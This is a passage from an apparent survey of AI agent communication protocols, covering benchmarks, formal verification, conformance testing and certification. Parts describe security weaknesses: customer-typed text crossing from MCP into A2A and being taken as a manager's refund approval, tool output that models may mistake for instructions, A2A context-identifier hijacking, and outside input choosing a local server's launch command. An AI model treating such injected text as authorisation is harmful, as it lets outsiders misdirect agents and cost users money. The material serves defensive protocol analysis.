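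Sinha and colleagues split each exchange into creating the message, setting up the connection and sending. On the M1 machine, setting up the connection took 62.7 milliseconds with the official A2A library and 2.6 with NLIP, which accounts for nearly the whole gap. They suggest that the A2A library fetches and reads the other agent's Agent Card and creates a new client for every request, although they haven't confirmed this in the code. NLIP is faster partly because it has no step for discovering what the other agent can do, so a caller that needs this information has to get it some other way.

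### Separating the protocol from the library

The two A2A libraries follow the same specification, so A2A can't be the reason their speeds differ. On the M1 machine, the official library was 61.6 milliseconds slower than NLIP and 38 milliseconds slower than python-a2a. At least 38 of the 61.6 milliseconds, or about 60%, therefore come from something that A2A doesn't require. On the M3 Pro, the official library was slightly faster than python-a2a, so these results don't show which library is faster in general.

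Sinha and colleagues then had the official library cache its connection set-up, so that later requests reused the result. On the M1, the delay fell from 69.1 milliseconds to 19.9, and NLIP was still 2.75 times as fast. On the M3 Pro, it fell to 9.6 milliseconds, close to NLIP's 7.6. In a larger test on the M3 Pro with 200 longer questions, the cached library was slightly slower than NLIP at one handoff (9.5 milliseconds against 8.8) and slightly faster at the other (9.0 against 10.5).

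A2A permits at least some of this reuse, since Ghumare describes the Agent Card as public and cacheable. Every program that follows A2A has to do whatever A2A requires, so the protocol itself can't take more time than the fastest of these programs. In this larger test, the fastest A2A program took about as long as NLIP. The argument assumes that this program doesn't skip any step the specification requires, which conformance tests would need to check.

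Caching also increased the time for sending a message, which Sinha and colleagues can't explain. On the M1, this time rose from 5.2 to 18.1 milliseconds, which offset part of the saving, while on the M3 Pro it rose only from 4.2 to 7.8 milliseconds. They tested only one NLIP library and sent requests one at a time, so results might differ on a busy server.

This is the clearest separation of protocol and implementation in any of the benchmarks, and it required only a second library and one changed setting. Du and colleagues used one library per protocol and plan to compare several. Both studies also used A2A libraries from before version 1.0, which changed the Agent Card and the streaming rules.

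### When the whole design changes

*Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) compares MCP with A2A, although the two protocols do different jobs. The test application uses four public data sources to answer questions about open-source software projects. In the MCP design, one agent calls four tool servers. In the A2A design, a coordinator divides the question among four specialist agents, which work in parallel, and then combines their answers. A hybrid design uses keywords to send simple questions to the MCP design and complex ones to the A2A design. All three designs used the same Claude Sonnet model, and each answered 30 questions five times, for 450 runs in total.

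| Questions | MCP only | A2A | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 8.9 s, 4,671 tokens, $0.017 | 19.8 s, 1,988 tokens, $0.016 | 10.6 s, 4,040 tokens, $0.016 |
| Medium | 30.3 s, 9,965 tokens, $0.044 | 36.0 s, 6,420 tokens, $0.052 | 34.8 s, 6,556 tokens, $0.048 |
| Complex | 51.8 s, 34,959 tokens, $0.130 | 45.1 s, 11,318 tokens, $0.079 | 45.9 s, 16,421 tokens, $0.094 |

For complex questions, the A2A design was faster and cost 39% less. Dobrovolskyi attributes this to the way the single agent keeps every tool's reply in its context and reprocesses them all at each step, whereas each specialist processes only its own part.

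That explanation is convincing, but it's about dividing the work, not about A2A. A coordinator could call the same four specialists as ordinary functions within one program, without an agent protocol, and would probably save about as many tokens. The specialists also query the data sources directly, so the A2A design doesn't use MCP. Besides the protocol, the comparison therefore changes the number of agents, what each one reads, whether they work in parallel and how they reach the data. In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues argue that such choices substantially affect performance.

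To isolate the effect of A2A, Dobrovolskyi would have to keep the coordinator and specialists and replace only the connection between them. Shekkizhar and colleagues did roughly this when they swapped A2A for a simple relay, and found no systematic difference in their agents' results. Dobrovolskyi's figures can still help a developer choose between these two designs for similar questions, but they don't help compare reliability, because none of the 450 runs failed.

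### Did the agents understand each other?

Tests of delay or recovery don't measure whether a payment is correct. If the payments agent refunded 5,000 dollars for a kettle, the refund message could still arrive quickly and intact over A2A, ACP, ANP, Agora or NLIP, and the test would record a success.

Of the measures in these benchmarks, the GAIA quality score comes closest to measuring whether the agents understood each other. A language model scores the log of each run partly on whether the agents communicated clearly and shared the necessary details. But a run can score 4 or 5 only if its answer is correct, so an average of 2.51 could mean that the agents often misunderstood each other, or that they understood each other well and got difficult questions wrong.

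A better rating wouldn't fully solve this, because the agents in ProtocolBench all run on the same model and come from the same team. If the sender takes a number to be in cents, the receiver probably does too. Keeping the agents fixed makes the comparison of protocols fair, but it also excludes the case where a missing rule does the most harm, which is when two companies have built their agents separately.

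A benchmark could include that situation by pairing many agents from different developers and checking whether each receiver did what the sender meant. Researchers would run the same pairs over each protocol and vary the content rules, for example by requiring a unit with every amount. Sun and colleagues' experiment on lost approvals did part of this, since it fixed the intended restriction in advance and counted the actions that broke it.

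## Checking the specifications themselves

Anyone could have found the fault in the refund schema by reading it, without running an agent. Researchers have examined agent protocols similarly, either by comparing what the documents cover or by turning their rules into a model that a program can search.

### Eighteen protocols on nine criteria

The April 2026 survey by Yuan and colleagues rates 18 protocols on three criteria for each of its three layers:

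| Layer | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Communication | transport, streaming, security |
| Syntactic | schemas, the lifecycle of a task or session, error handling |
| Semantic | clarifying a message, keeping a shared context, verifying that a result matches the intent |

Each protocol gets one of three marks on each criterion: explicit support, partial support (including support that depends on the implementation), or little to no support. The marks are based mainly on official specifications and stated design goals.

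Thirteen of the 18 protocols explicitly define how messages travel, and at least 12 define schemas. Only A2A, Agora and PXP get the top mark for clarification, while eight protocols get it for shared context. Only Agora and PXP get the top mark on all three semantic criteria. MCP gets the lowest mark on all three.

Some of these marks are debatable. MCP's "input_required" result, for example, looks like at least partial support for clarification. The sample is also mixed, since it includes an entry called CrowdES that gets the lowest mark on all nine criteria, and agents.json, a format for describing web services that Yuan and colleagues don't regard as a full protocol. They describe the table as an interpretive summary and not a ranking, and I trust the overall pattern more than the exact counts.

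They argue that because semantic support is missing, developers later have to put the rules about meaning into each system's prompts and adapters. Their description of a complete semantic layer includes data with units attached, which would have prevented the refund error. But a table of features can't show whether a protocol's rules, each sensible on its own, can together lead to a bad result.

### How a program searches a set of rules

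A model checker can answer that question for a simplified version of the protocol. Zheng and Zhang used one called TLC, which reads models written in the specification language TLA+. The analyst first turns the protocol's requirements into a starting state and a list of permitted steps from one state to another:

$$Spec \triangleq Init \land \Box[Next]_{vars}$$

$Init$ describes the starting state and $Next$ the permitted steps. The box means "always", and the subscript allows steps in which nothing in the model changes. The analyst also supplies an invariant, a condition that should hold in every state the system can reach. TLC works out every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on until it finds no new ones. If the invariant fails in any state, TLC returns the steps that led to it, called a counterexample.

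One of Zheng and Zhang's invariants concerns delegation. An agent may pass on only powers it holds, which they formalise roughly as follows:

$$\forall X \neq Y:\ \mathit{passed}(X,Y) \subseteq \mathit{original}(X)$$

The powers that agent $X$ has passed to agent $Y$ must all be among the powers $X$ had at the start.

Suppose the online shop's support agent works with a courier's agent and a warehouse's agent. There are two powers, `read` (look at an order) and `refund`. The support agent starts with both, the courier's agent with `read`, and the warehouse's agent with neither. A state records who has passed which power to whom. With six ordered pairs of agents and two powers there are 12 yes-or-no entries, so 2¹² = 4,096 states are conceivable. The specification has a single rule, that an agent may pass on any power it has, however it got it. The search goes like this:

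1. At the start, nobody has passed on anything, so the invariant holds.
2. Six first steps are possible. The support agent can pass either power to either of the others, and the courier's agent can pass `read` to either of the others. The invariant holds after each.
3. After one of those steps, the courier's agent has `refund`, and it can now pass that power to the warehouse's agent. The invariant fails, because the courier's agent didn't have `refund` at the start.

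The counterexample therefore has two steps. Every agent followed the rule, and none needed bad intentions; for example, the courier may have asked the warehouse to deal with a damaged parcel.

The shop could repair the specification by letting agents pass on only their original powers. Just six of the 12 entries could then become true, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 reachable states. The invariant holds in all of them.

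However, the courier's agent held `refund` when it passed that power on. The word "original" makes the formula stricter than the sentence it is meant to express. If the formula referred to current powers instead, the search would find no counterexample, and a shop that wants couriers to subcontract refunds would prefer that version. A counterexample shows that the rules and the invariant are inconsistent, and a person still has to decide which to change.

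### Whose rules did the protocols break?

Zheng and Zhang applied this method in March 2026 to MCP, A2A, ANP, ACP and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. They extracted the clauses that affect behaviour (37 for MCP) from each protocol's documents and noted whether each was a MUST, a SHOULD or a MAY. They also labelled every step in their models as something the protocol permits, a fault that can occur by itself (such as an expired login) or an attacker's act. These labels show which counterexamples need an attacker.

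The researchers checked 11 principles, including verifiable identity, user consent, a record of every operation and safe behaviour after an error. They found 33 violations in the specifications of the five protocols. They turned counterexamples into 42 tests of official software kits and servers. They report confirming violations in real software with these tests, but they withheld the details to give developers time to respond.

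The 33 violations aren't 33 breaches of the protocols' own rules, because many of the requirements came from Zheng and Zhang. They label each requirement by its source:

| Source of the requirement | Example | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|
| A MUST in the specification | MCP servers must sanitize tool outputs | The software doesn't conform |
| A SHOULD in the specification | MCP servers should make access tokens expire | The software lacks a recommended protection |
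| The researchers' security principles | Agents must not pass on powers beyond their own (A2A has no such rule) | The protocol lacks a rule that the researchers want |
| The researchers' idea of a complete protocol | A protocol must define its message format fully (ANP's is minimal) | The protocol leaves a whole area thin |

Of the nine examples they classify this way, only two are based on a MUST. Three are based on a SHOULD, and four on the researchers' own requirements. Most of the researchers' requirements seem reasonable to me, but a protocol's designers could reject one without contradicting themselves.

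Even an apparent breach of a MUST rule needs careful interpretation. MCP requires servers to sanitize tool outputs, which here means removing or neutralising text that a model might mistake for an instruction. Zheng and Zhang found that MCP's reference software kit does none of this. But the rule applies to servers, and a developer who builds a server with the kit could add the missing step. MCP's *security best practices* contain a clearer rule, which explicitly forbids a server from forwarding a client's access token unchanged to another service ("token passthrough"). A server that does this is at fault whatever an analyst's model contains.

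### The June study

Zheng and Zhang extended the work with three other researchers. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, checked the same five protocols again:

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in single protocols | 33 | 35 |
| Tests on software | 42 | 80 |
| Models that combine protocols | 5 | 8 |
| Violations in the combined models | 20 of 21 checks | 30 of 43 checks |

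This time they published the results for all 55 pairings of a protocol with a principle. Besides the 35 violations, 10 checks passed and 10 didn't apply or fell outside the study. All five protocols failed the checks on user consent, records of operations, withdrawal of credentials and safe behaviour after errors. The missing records correspond to one of the two failures that Shekkizhar and colleagues attributed to the protocol alone, in which nobody can trace an action back to the instruction that authorised it.

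The new tests also settle most of the doubt about sanitizing. Three official MCP reference servers passed along unchanged text that they should have sanitized, so the breach isn't limited to a kit whose gaps developers might fill. Tests also confirmed four of A2A's violations, on delegation, consent, records and credentials, but unlike the MCP breach, none of them breaks a rule in the protocol's specification.

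It's unclear how many of the 35 violations occur in real software. The paper reports that tests confirmed 12, none of them for the Agent Client Protocol, but its summary of the tests lists about 20, including six for that protocol.

In the MCP model, a session could close while its credential stayed valid, even without an attacker. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed sessions, so this finding no longer applies in that form. Version 1.0.1 of A2A, from May 2026, added a way for extensions to introduce new data, requirements and state machines, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026). An analysis of the core A2A specification could therefore miss rules that a particular pair of agents follows.

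### Failures between two protocols

Many systems use more than one protocol. Suppose the shop's support agent looks up an order through MCP, and the order contains a note the customer typed, "refund approved by the manager". The support agent's software copies the note into an A2A message to the payments agent. If nothing marks the words as the customer's, the payments agent may mistake them for the support agent's decision. Every message is valid under its protocol, but the system lacks a requirement that text from a tool stay labeled with its source and not expand what the next agent is allowed to do.

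Zheng and colleagues call the software that connects two protocols a bridge. For each pair, they combined the two models, added the bridge's actions and checked whether protections on one side survived the crossing:

| Combination | Failed checks | What no rule adequately controls |
|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 7 of 9 | whether tool output can increase an agent's powers |
| MCP server behind another MCP server | 5 of 7 | trust in a server that the client can't see |
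| MCP and the Agent Client Protocol | 4 of 6 | whether tool output can lead to changes in local files |
| MCP and ACP | 3 of 4 | whether a request can avoid a consent step by taking the other route |
| A2A and ACP | 3 of 5 | how to reconcile two ideas of authority |
| ANP and MCP | 3 of 4 | whether content from a verified agent is safe |
| ANP and A2A | 3 of 4 | what a verified agent may delegate |
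| A2A across organisations | 2 of 4 | growth of powers at the boundary |

The share of checks that failed fell from 20 of 21 in March to 30 of 43 in June, but this isn't evidence of improvement because the June study modelled more combinations and included 12 checks that the bridge itself behaves properly, for example that it doesn't hide a record of delegation. Neither figure is an estimate of how often real systems fail.

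Tests on software covered only two of the eight combinations, chained MCP servers and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol. For the other six, including MCP with A2A, the evidence comes only from the models. A real bridge might label the origin of every message even though no protocol requires it.

Perhaps more usefully, Zheng and colleagues looked for the party responsible for each protection in four of the protocols and found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, a specification assigned the responsibility but the software kit had no way to enforce it. No specification made anyone responsible for the behaviour of bridges. This is the same problem as the safety check that every coder in a team left to somebody else, except that here the coders work for different organisations.

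Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that MCP has no mandatory check that ties a tool to its provider, so an application connected to several MCP servers can run the wrong provider's tool by accident. If two airlines' servers both offered `search_flights`, for example, the travel assistant could search one airline while the user was asking about the other.

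### What remains when everyone complies

In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) assumed that every party obeys each MUST and SHOULD in the A2A specification and turns on every optional safeguard. This makes it easier to separate gaps in the specification from careless use, because any failure that remains must come from the specification if their analysis is right.

With the help of language models, they broke version 1.0.0 of the specification into 929 statements. Fewer than a third described a state or a change of state, and from these they built a model with 37 states and 76 transitions. A language model then searched this model for possible security failures, so the search was not exhaustive like TLC's. Five runs produced 17 candidate failures. An automated check removed one, and three of the researchers reviewed the rest by hand. They confirmed 11, discarded one duplicate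 and rejected four because existing rules prevented the problem.

A language model given only the specification proposed nine failures in two runs, and all nine were wrong, mostly because it had overlooked rules elsewhere in the document. This small comparison suggests that an unaided model's list of gaps in a specification is unreliable unless checked.

One confirmed gap concerns the context identifier, which groups related tasks into a conversation. A2A ties each task to the client that created it, but no rule ties a context to its creator, and a server may accept an identifier that the client chose. Lotfi and colleagues describe deliberate misuse, but the gap could also cause accidents. If two shops use the same payments agent and both name a context after order A-1093, the second shop's request could continue the first shop's conversation. The researchers propose that the server record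 who owns each context. They reported this gap to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on the specification.

A2A also doesn't carry the original requester's identity through a chain of agents, so the last agent can't verify whom it is working for. The team at Eon that moved three agents behind A2A ran into the same limitation in practice, which supports the analysis of the text.

Zheng and colleagues gave A2A a pass for capability attestation, which ties a list of skills to the agent that published it. Lotfi and colleagues report a gap because nobody verifies the skills an agent lists. These findings differ but can both be right, since a signature can prove who wrote a claim without proving that the claim is true. A reader who sees only the "pass" might trust the list too much.

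### Gaps, forks and different readings

Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, offer an exact way to describe an incomplete rule. Let $\Delta(s,m)$ be the set of next states that a specification allows when message $m$ arrives in state $s$. The case is well specified if the set has one member:

$$|\Delta(s,m)| = 1$$

If the set is empty, the specification has a gap, and somebody has to write a rule. Lynch's file-transfer scheme had a gap because it had no rule for ending a transfer. If the set has two or more members, the specification has a fork, and somebody has to narrow the existing rule or let the parties negotiate the choice. The phrase "amount in the standard unit of the currency" would create a fork.

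Their program uses this idea to guide a language model through a specification. They studied mobile-network protocols, not agent protocols, but their study is the most thorough test of the approach. Two experts accepted 185 of the program's 197 findings. Without the guidance, fewer than half of the models' findings held up on inspection. In a third of them, the models reported as faults choices that the standard deliberately leaves open.

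Dang and colleagues also ran two independently written programs on the cases they found, and the programs behaved differently in 60 of them. When a valid message contained an outdated session number, for example, one program released a single session, while the other disconnected the device entirely. This comes close to linking unclear rules to bugs, which the studies of MCP bug reports did not do. Most of the other findings may be harmless in practice, or may matter only when a third team interprets the text differently.

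### A dispute over MCP

People may agree on how a program behaves but disagree about who is at fault for a vulnerability. MCP lets an application start a server on its own machine by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that several products allowed outside input to reach that configuration, which let an outsider choose the command.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* places the fault in MCP's architecture, because the official software kits in every supported language share the behaviour. It lists ten affected products, three of which had been patched at the time. The company argues that a list of permitted commands in the kits would have protected all the projects built on them. It says Anthropic declined to change the design, called the behaviour "expected" and considered filtering the input to be the developers'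 job. OX Security sells protection against this problem, so it has an interest in describing the problem as widespread.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states the project's position on such local servers, without mentioning OX Security. An application and a server it starts may have the same privileges on the machine, and the kit doesn't protect either from the other. Anyone who runs a server with fewer privileges has to enforce the separation themselves. The project accepts reports of flaws in the specification, but it considers this lack of protection intentional.

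The policy covers a hostile server or application, whereas OX Security raised the slightly different case of an outsider who reaches the configuration through a carelessly built product. I find the project's boundary defensible, because an application that starts local programs has to run commands of some kind. But when so many teams make the same mistake, adding a safeguard to the shared kits would probably take less work than repairing each product separately. OX Security proposes such a safeguard, although it calls it a change to the protocol. So the disputed fault is mainly in the kits' design, and a new sentence in the specification wouldn't by itself change what they do.

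### What the models leave out

A formal model can be wrong about the protocol. *SecGoal* (2026) explains that prose often omits details that a formal property needs, and that its terms may not match the names in the model. Replaying a counterexample on real software catches some of these errors, but it can't catch a failure that the model wrongly excludes, because there is no counterexample to replay.

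The searches are also finite. Zheng and Zhang's first models had two or three agents and two powers, and the June models allowed at most 12 operations. Any counterexample within those limits is valid for the model, but if a search finds none, a larger system may still fail. Suppose a protocol kept a list of who had authorised a task, with room for only three names. A search with three agents would find no fault, but a chain of five would lose the first name, the customer's.

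A proof can cover systems of any size. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes an environment in which AI agents use TLC for quick feedback while writing a proof, which a separate program then checks. This could make such proofs much less work to produce for agent protocols, but a proof, like a search, applies only to what the model contains.

Free text is the largest omission. *μACP* (2026) presents a small protocol for agents with limited resources, checks it with TLC and proves some of its properties. It shows, for example, that the protocol's resource counters never fall below zero. But it leaves message content out of the TLC model, so the model can't represent a disagreement about what a message means. Zheng and colleagues represent some effects of content, such as whether untrusted text has reached an agent, but not how a language model interprets a particular sentence. A model that recorded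 only whether a handoff mentioned a missing approval would represent "do not send until security approves" and "approval is a formality" as the same state.

An analyst could easily add the refund error to a model. The sender and the receiver would each use either cents or dollars, and the invariant would require the amount paid to equal the amount approved. Two of the four combinations would fail, and TLC would find one immediately. But an analyst who thought to include the unit would already have noticed that the schema lacked it.

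## Conformance testing and certification

A model checker can find faults in a protocol's rules, but it can't show whether a program follows them. Conformance tests check this by running the program. Certification adds a statement by a responsible body, based on specified evidence, that a named object meets named requirements. Agent protocols now have a good deal of conformance testing but hardly any certification.

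### How MCP tests its software kits

MCP has software development kits (SDKs) for several programming languages, such as Python and Go. Each SDK's maintainers turn the English specification into code, and two careful teams can interpret the same sentence differently. Carleton (2026), who leads MCP's work on conformance tests, describes the protocol's core promise as "compatibility without coordination", meaning that a client built with one SDK should work with a server built with another, even if the two teams have never spoken.

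The Model Context Protocol project has a shared test suite for servers and clients. The suite tests a server by connecting to it and sending requests, and tests a client by starting the client program and acting as the server. The program under test is usually a small sample that the maintainers of a software development kit built with that kit, so the result applies to the kit and not to any company's own server.

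A new rule used to be able to become official long before anyone wrote a test for it. The Model Context Protocol project closed this gap with SEP-2484. (A SEP, or Specification Enhancement Proposal, is the document in which people propose a change to MCP.) A proposal that changes observable behaviour now can't become final until three things exist:

- a test scenario in the shared suite
- a working sample of the new feature that passes the scenario
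- a traceability file with a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal

Each row lists either the check that covers the requirement or the reason for excluding it. A program that breaks a SHOULD statement gets a warning instead of a failure, and a MAY statement needs no row. Behaviour counts as observable if the other party could detect it, for example from a message, an HTTP status code or a local program's output.

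Before SEP-2484, the Model Context Protocol project already required a working sample implementation. But a sample in TypeScript shows only one valid way to read a rule, so the maintainer of the Rust SDK can learn little from it about whether the Rust code is correct. Writing a test can also show that a rule is ambiguous while it is still easy to fix. Under the project's current guidelines, anyone may write the test scenario, the proposal's sponsor confirms that the traceability file is complete, and the conformance suite's maintainers review the test code.

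### Four error codes for a missing file

Suppose the online shop's support agent requests the returns policy from a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, but somebody has deleted the file. The server should report that the file doesn't exist. MCP developers compared the eight software development kits that handled this case themselves and found four different error codes. The C#, Rust, Java, Go and PHP kits sent −32002, TypeScript sent −32602, Kotlin sent −32603 and Python sent 0. A client had to check for all four codes to tell a missing file from other errors.

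Proposal SEP-2164 settled on error code −32602, which servers MUST now send when a requested file is missing. They SHOULD include the file's address, and they MUST NOT return an empty list of contents, because that could also mean that the file exists but is empty. The rule addresses the well-formed but wrong replies seen in bug reports, but only for missing files.

A tester can check all of this by requesting a file that doesn't exist and reading the reply. *Conformance Coverage*, a page from the independent MCP library mcpkit, includes the official traceability data and lists two tested requirements and one exclusion for this proposal. The proposal places three requirements on servers, so one of them either shares a row with another requirement or has no row.

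The exclusion concerns clients, which SHOULD still accept the old error code, −32002. The stated reason for the exclusion is that a client's handling of errors isn't visible from outside. The final Model Context Protocol (2026) specification forbids new implementations from sending the old code but still advises clients to accept it, because older servers will keep sending it.

The shop's client could pass every test even if it doesn't follow the advice. Suppose it connects to a server that nobody has updated since 2025. The client receives −32002 and reports an unknown error to the model, which retries several times instead of telling the customer that the policy is missing.

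### What the tests leave out

A snapshot of the mcpkit page from before the July 2026 release covers 12 proposals with 159 requirements. The suite had checks for 79 of the requirements. The project had excluded another 78 and had not yet written checks for the remaining 2.

Some of the exclusions are not gaps. Eighteen concern rules that another proposal had made unnecessary or that had moved to an optional extension. About nine are pending features the test software lacks, such as a way to test clients that talk to a local server. Most of the remaining 51 concern behaviour the testers regard as invisible from outside, including how a client stores passwords and when it refreshes saved data.

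The project's stated reasons for excluding two rules show the limits of this kind of testing. One rule forbids clients to assume they will receive a refresh token, which renews a login. The project excluded it because assuming something is "mental-state". The other rule requires a server's question to relate to the request that prompted it. The test software can't check this without understanding the application. If the flight-search server asked for the user's shoe size in the middle of a search, the suite would accept the question as valid.

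Tests can still check the effects of some rules when they cannot observe compliance directly. An MCP server may give a client saved state to send back later, and it must protect that state against tampering. The project excluded this rule because outsiders cannot see how the server protects the state. However, the suite includes a test that alters the state, sends it back and checks whether the server refuses it.

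The summary labels on mcpkit's page are easy to misread. A proposal is marked "pass" when none of its requirements still needs a check, so SEP-837 has that status with one requirement tested and four excluded. SEP-2484 doesn't apply to proposals that became final before it took effect, so older rules may have no test and no recorded reason for lacking one.

### Disputes and pass rates

Conformance tests can be wrong, so SEP-2484 treats any disagreement between a test and the specification as a bug in the test. A developer who thinks a test contradicts the specification opens an issue and cites the relevant sentence. The suite's maintainers can label the test as disputed, then correct it, ask for a clearer rule, or explain why the test is right. If they and the developer can't agree on what the specification means, either side can ask MCP's core maintainers for a ruling.

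The results feed into the tiers described in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required tests passed | 100% | 80% | no minimum |
| Support for new features | before the specification's release | within six months | no commitment |
| Critical bugs fixed | within 7 days | within two weeks | no requirement |

Maintainers run the suite on their own kit and publish the results, and a working group assigns each kit a tier. The group may move a Tier 1 kit to a lower tier if a test fails continuously for four weeks on its latest stable release. It may also move a Tier 2 kit down if more than 20% of the kit's tests fail.

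The percentages cover only required tests, and exclude experimental features, skipped tests and tests with unresolved disputes. Excluding disputed tests is fair to maintainers, who shouldn't lose their tier over a faulty test. But people dispute tests mainly when they interpret a rule differently, and those are the rules on which two kits are most likely to behave differently. A kit can therefore score 100% while its maintainers and another team disagree about what a rule means.

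### The July 2026 revision

The revision of 28 July was the first to require conformance tests as part of the proposal process, according to Carleton (2026). It was a difficult first test of that requirement because it removed sessions and changed how servers request more information. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported that the four kits then in Tier 1 (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#) supported the new version on the day of release. The Ruby kit reached Tier 1 later in the year, passing every required test for both scored versions of the specification, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog.

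The PHP software development kit (SDK) for Model Context Protocol shows why a single grade can mislead. The protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in an official audit in August, the SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests. Of the 40 client failures, 38 involved logins. The SDK also had no stable release, so it stayed in Tier 3, the tier for experimental SDKs. A team that only wants to build a server could reasonably care more about the server results than the tier.

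Rules also changed while people were preparing to test them. All 12 requirements in SEP-2260 were eventually excluded, ten of them because another proposal in the same release had made them unnecessary. In November, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced a fixed calendar that should reduce this waste. Proposals must be final two and a half months before a release. Beta versions of the Tier 1 kits follow a month later, so that developers can try clients and servers together while there is still time for corrections. In the last month, the project will accept only critical fixes. The next release is due on 30 March 2027.

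The suite can test only cases that someone anticipated, so it is also important to test real clients with real servers. The Agentic AI Foundation describes MCP Debugger, a tool that runs many of the official checks on a developer's server. The tool's developer notes that development kits can have hidden gaps soon after a new version, and hopes to turn failures between real clients and servers into new checks.

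### A2A's test kits

A2A also has an official test kit. According to the documentation of the Elixir library a2a, published on Hex, the kit runs against a live server, and its test categories are mandatory requirements, capabilities, quality and features. Each requirement has a code, such as CORE-SEND-001, which developers can use to find the relevant section of the specification and the requirement's tests, according to SkillsMP's *run-tck*. The kit gives the server one of four grades, from non-compliant to full-featured. Since it tests only servers, it can't show whether a client interprets their replies correctly.

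The A2A Project also maintains an integration test kit, which comes closer to real use. In each scenario, agents built with different software development kits run together. Developers run a short set of scenarios for each proposed code change and a longer set every night, with work passing through several agents in turn.

Agents that companies have put online may do much worse than the kits. According to the documentation of a2a-compliance, an independent test tool, A2A's maintainers have reported that almost no real-world endpoints comply. This second-hand claim comes without a method, and its meaning depends on the threshold for compliance. If breaking a single MUST requirement makes an endpoint non-compliant, many of these endpoints may still work for most callers.

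### Four things a certificate could cover

The word "certified" could apply to a specification, one implementation of it, a pair of programs or a complete deployed system. These need different evidence:

| Object | What the certificate would claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Parties that follow the rules get acceptable results | Formal analysis, and several teams' independent readings |
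| Implementation | This version of a program follows the rules | Conformance tests |
| Pair | These two versions complete these tasks together | Joint tests that compare the result with what the sender meant |
| Deployed system | These agents, with these models and instructions, do this job acceptably | Many runs of realistic tasks, then monitoring and new tests after changes |

The kettle refund shows that one certificate implies little about another. Both agents would have passed a conformance test against the schema, but they would have immediately failed a joint test that compared the amount paid with the amount approved.

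MCP's tiers come close to certification of implementations. The group responsible for them checks a named SDK against published requirements, but that group belongs to the project that wrote the requirements, and the tiers cover only official SDKs. Other developers can run the conformance suite and publish their results.

attesto_mcp_server's *Conformance evidence* is a careful example, which its maintainers label "not a certification". Their server passed all 37 scored scenarios for the July revision. It failed 9 of the 13 unscored ones, all of which concerned an optional extension that the server doesn't offer. The maintainers also connected the server to two official clients, and each client listed the tools, called one and checked the reply. The document identifies the exact source code and the exact version of the test suite, so a reader can tell which program the evidence covers.

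Two components can exchange valid messages and still be part of a system that does its job badly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your MCP Server Works. Your Agent Doesn't. Here's Why* describes a talk by two Red Hat engineers about servers that pass every test while the agents using them fail. Their solution was a separate tool that evaluates servers and agents together.

Responsibility for auditing the deployed system is also the hardest to assign. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company could commission an audit of a system it governs alone. If one of the agents, such as a payments agent, belongs to another company, the auditor needs that company's cooperation. In an open environment,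 the auditor may not know which agents will take part.

None of the standards bodies one might expect to certify agent protocols appears to do so yet:

- The US agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support standards and open protocols. NIST does validate encryption modules, but a validated module in an agent would be evidence only about its encryption.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes internet standards and doesn't certify products. Before a specification can reach its highest level, at least two independent implementations must work together.
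- The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) hosts a community group on agent protocols. The reports of such groups aren't W3C standards.
- Ecma published the NLIP standard for agent messages, which is different from vouching for any program that uses it.

AIUC-1, a private scheme from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, certifies companies' AI agents based on audits and tests. Each certificate covers one supplier's agent but not the arrangement between two suppliers.

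### Beliefs that nobody could check

An earlier generation of researchers tried to standardise what agents' messages mean, and ran into the "mental-state" problem on a larger scale. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published its *Communicative Act Library Specification* in 2002, long before language models. It defines message types such as "inform", "request" and "agree" by the beliefs and intentions of the agents. An agent $i$ may inform agent $j$ of a fact $\varphi$ only if the following holds:

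$$B_i\varphi \land \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\varphi \lor \mathit{Uif}_j\varphi)$$

The first part means that $i$ believes $\varphi$. The second means that $i$ doesn't believe that $j$ already has a view on $\varphi$, whether firm ($\mathit{Bif}$) or uncertain ($\mathit{Uif}$). The intended effect is that $j$ comes to believe $\varphi$ too.

Suppose a payments agent informs a support agent that it has paid a refund. Under FIPA's definition, the message conforms only if the payments agent believes it has paid the refund. A tester who sees only the messages can't tell whether it does. A tester with full access to the program would first have to decide which part of it counts as a belief, and that is no easier with a language model.

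Singh (1998) proposed a way out in *Agent Communication Languages*, which was to define messages by the public commitments they create. In notation from Singh's later work, a commitment has four parts:

$$C(\mathit{debtor},\ \mathit{creditor},\ \mathit{condition},\ \mathit{result})$$

The debtor owes the creditor the result once the condition holds. For the refund, it could look like this:

$$C(\text{payments agent},\ \text{support agent},\ \text{approved 5000 cents},\ \text{paid 5000 cents})$$

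An auditor can check the message log for the approval and the bank's records for the payment, without knowing what either agent believed. If the log shows the approval and 5,000 dollars left the account, the payments agent broke its commitment. The method requires both companies to agree on what counts as evidence, and someone must still specify that the amount is in cents. It also can't show whether the refund was sensible.

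### Certified messages in factories

Factories often send safety signals, such as the press of an emergency stop button, over the same network as ordinary data. IEC 61784-3 (2021), an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for such networks, lists possible errors, such as a message arriving corrupted, late, twice, in the wrong order or at the wrong device. A safety protocol needs a countermeasure for each. For example, a sequence number would have let Lynch's station recognise the repeated letter z.

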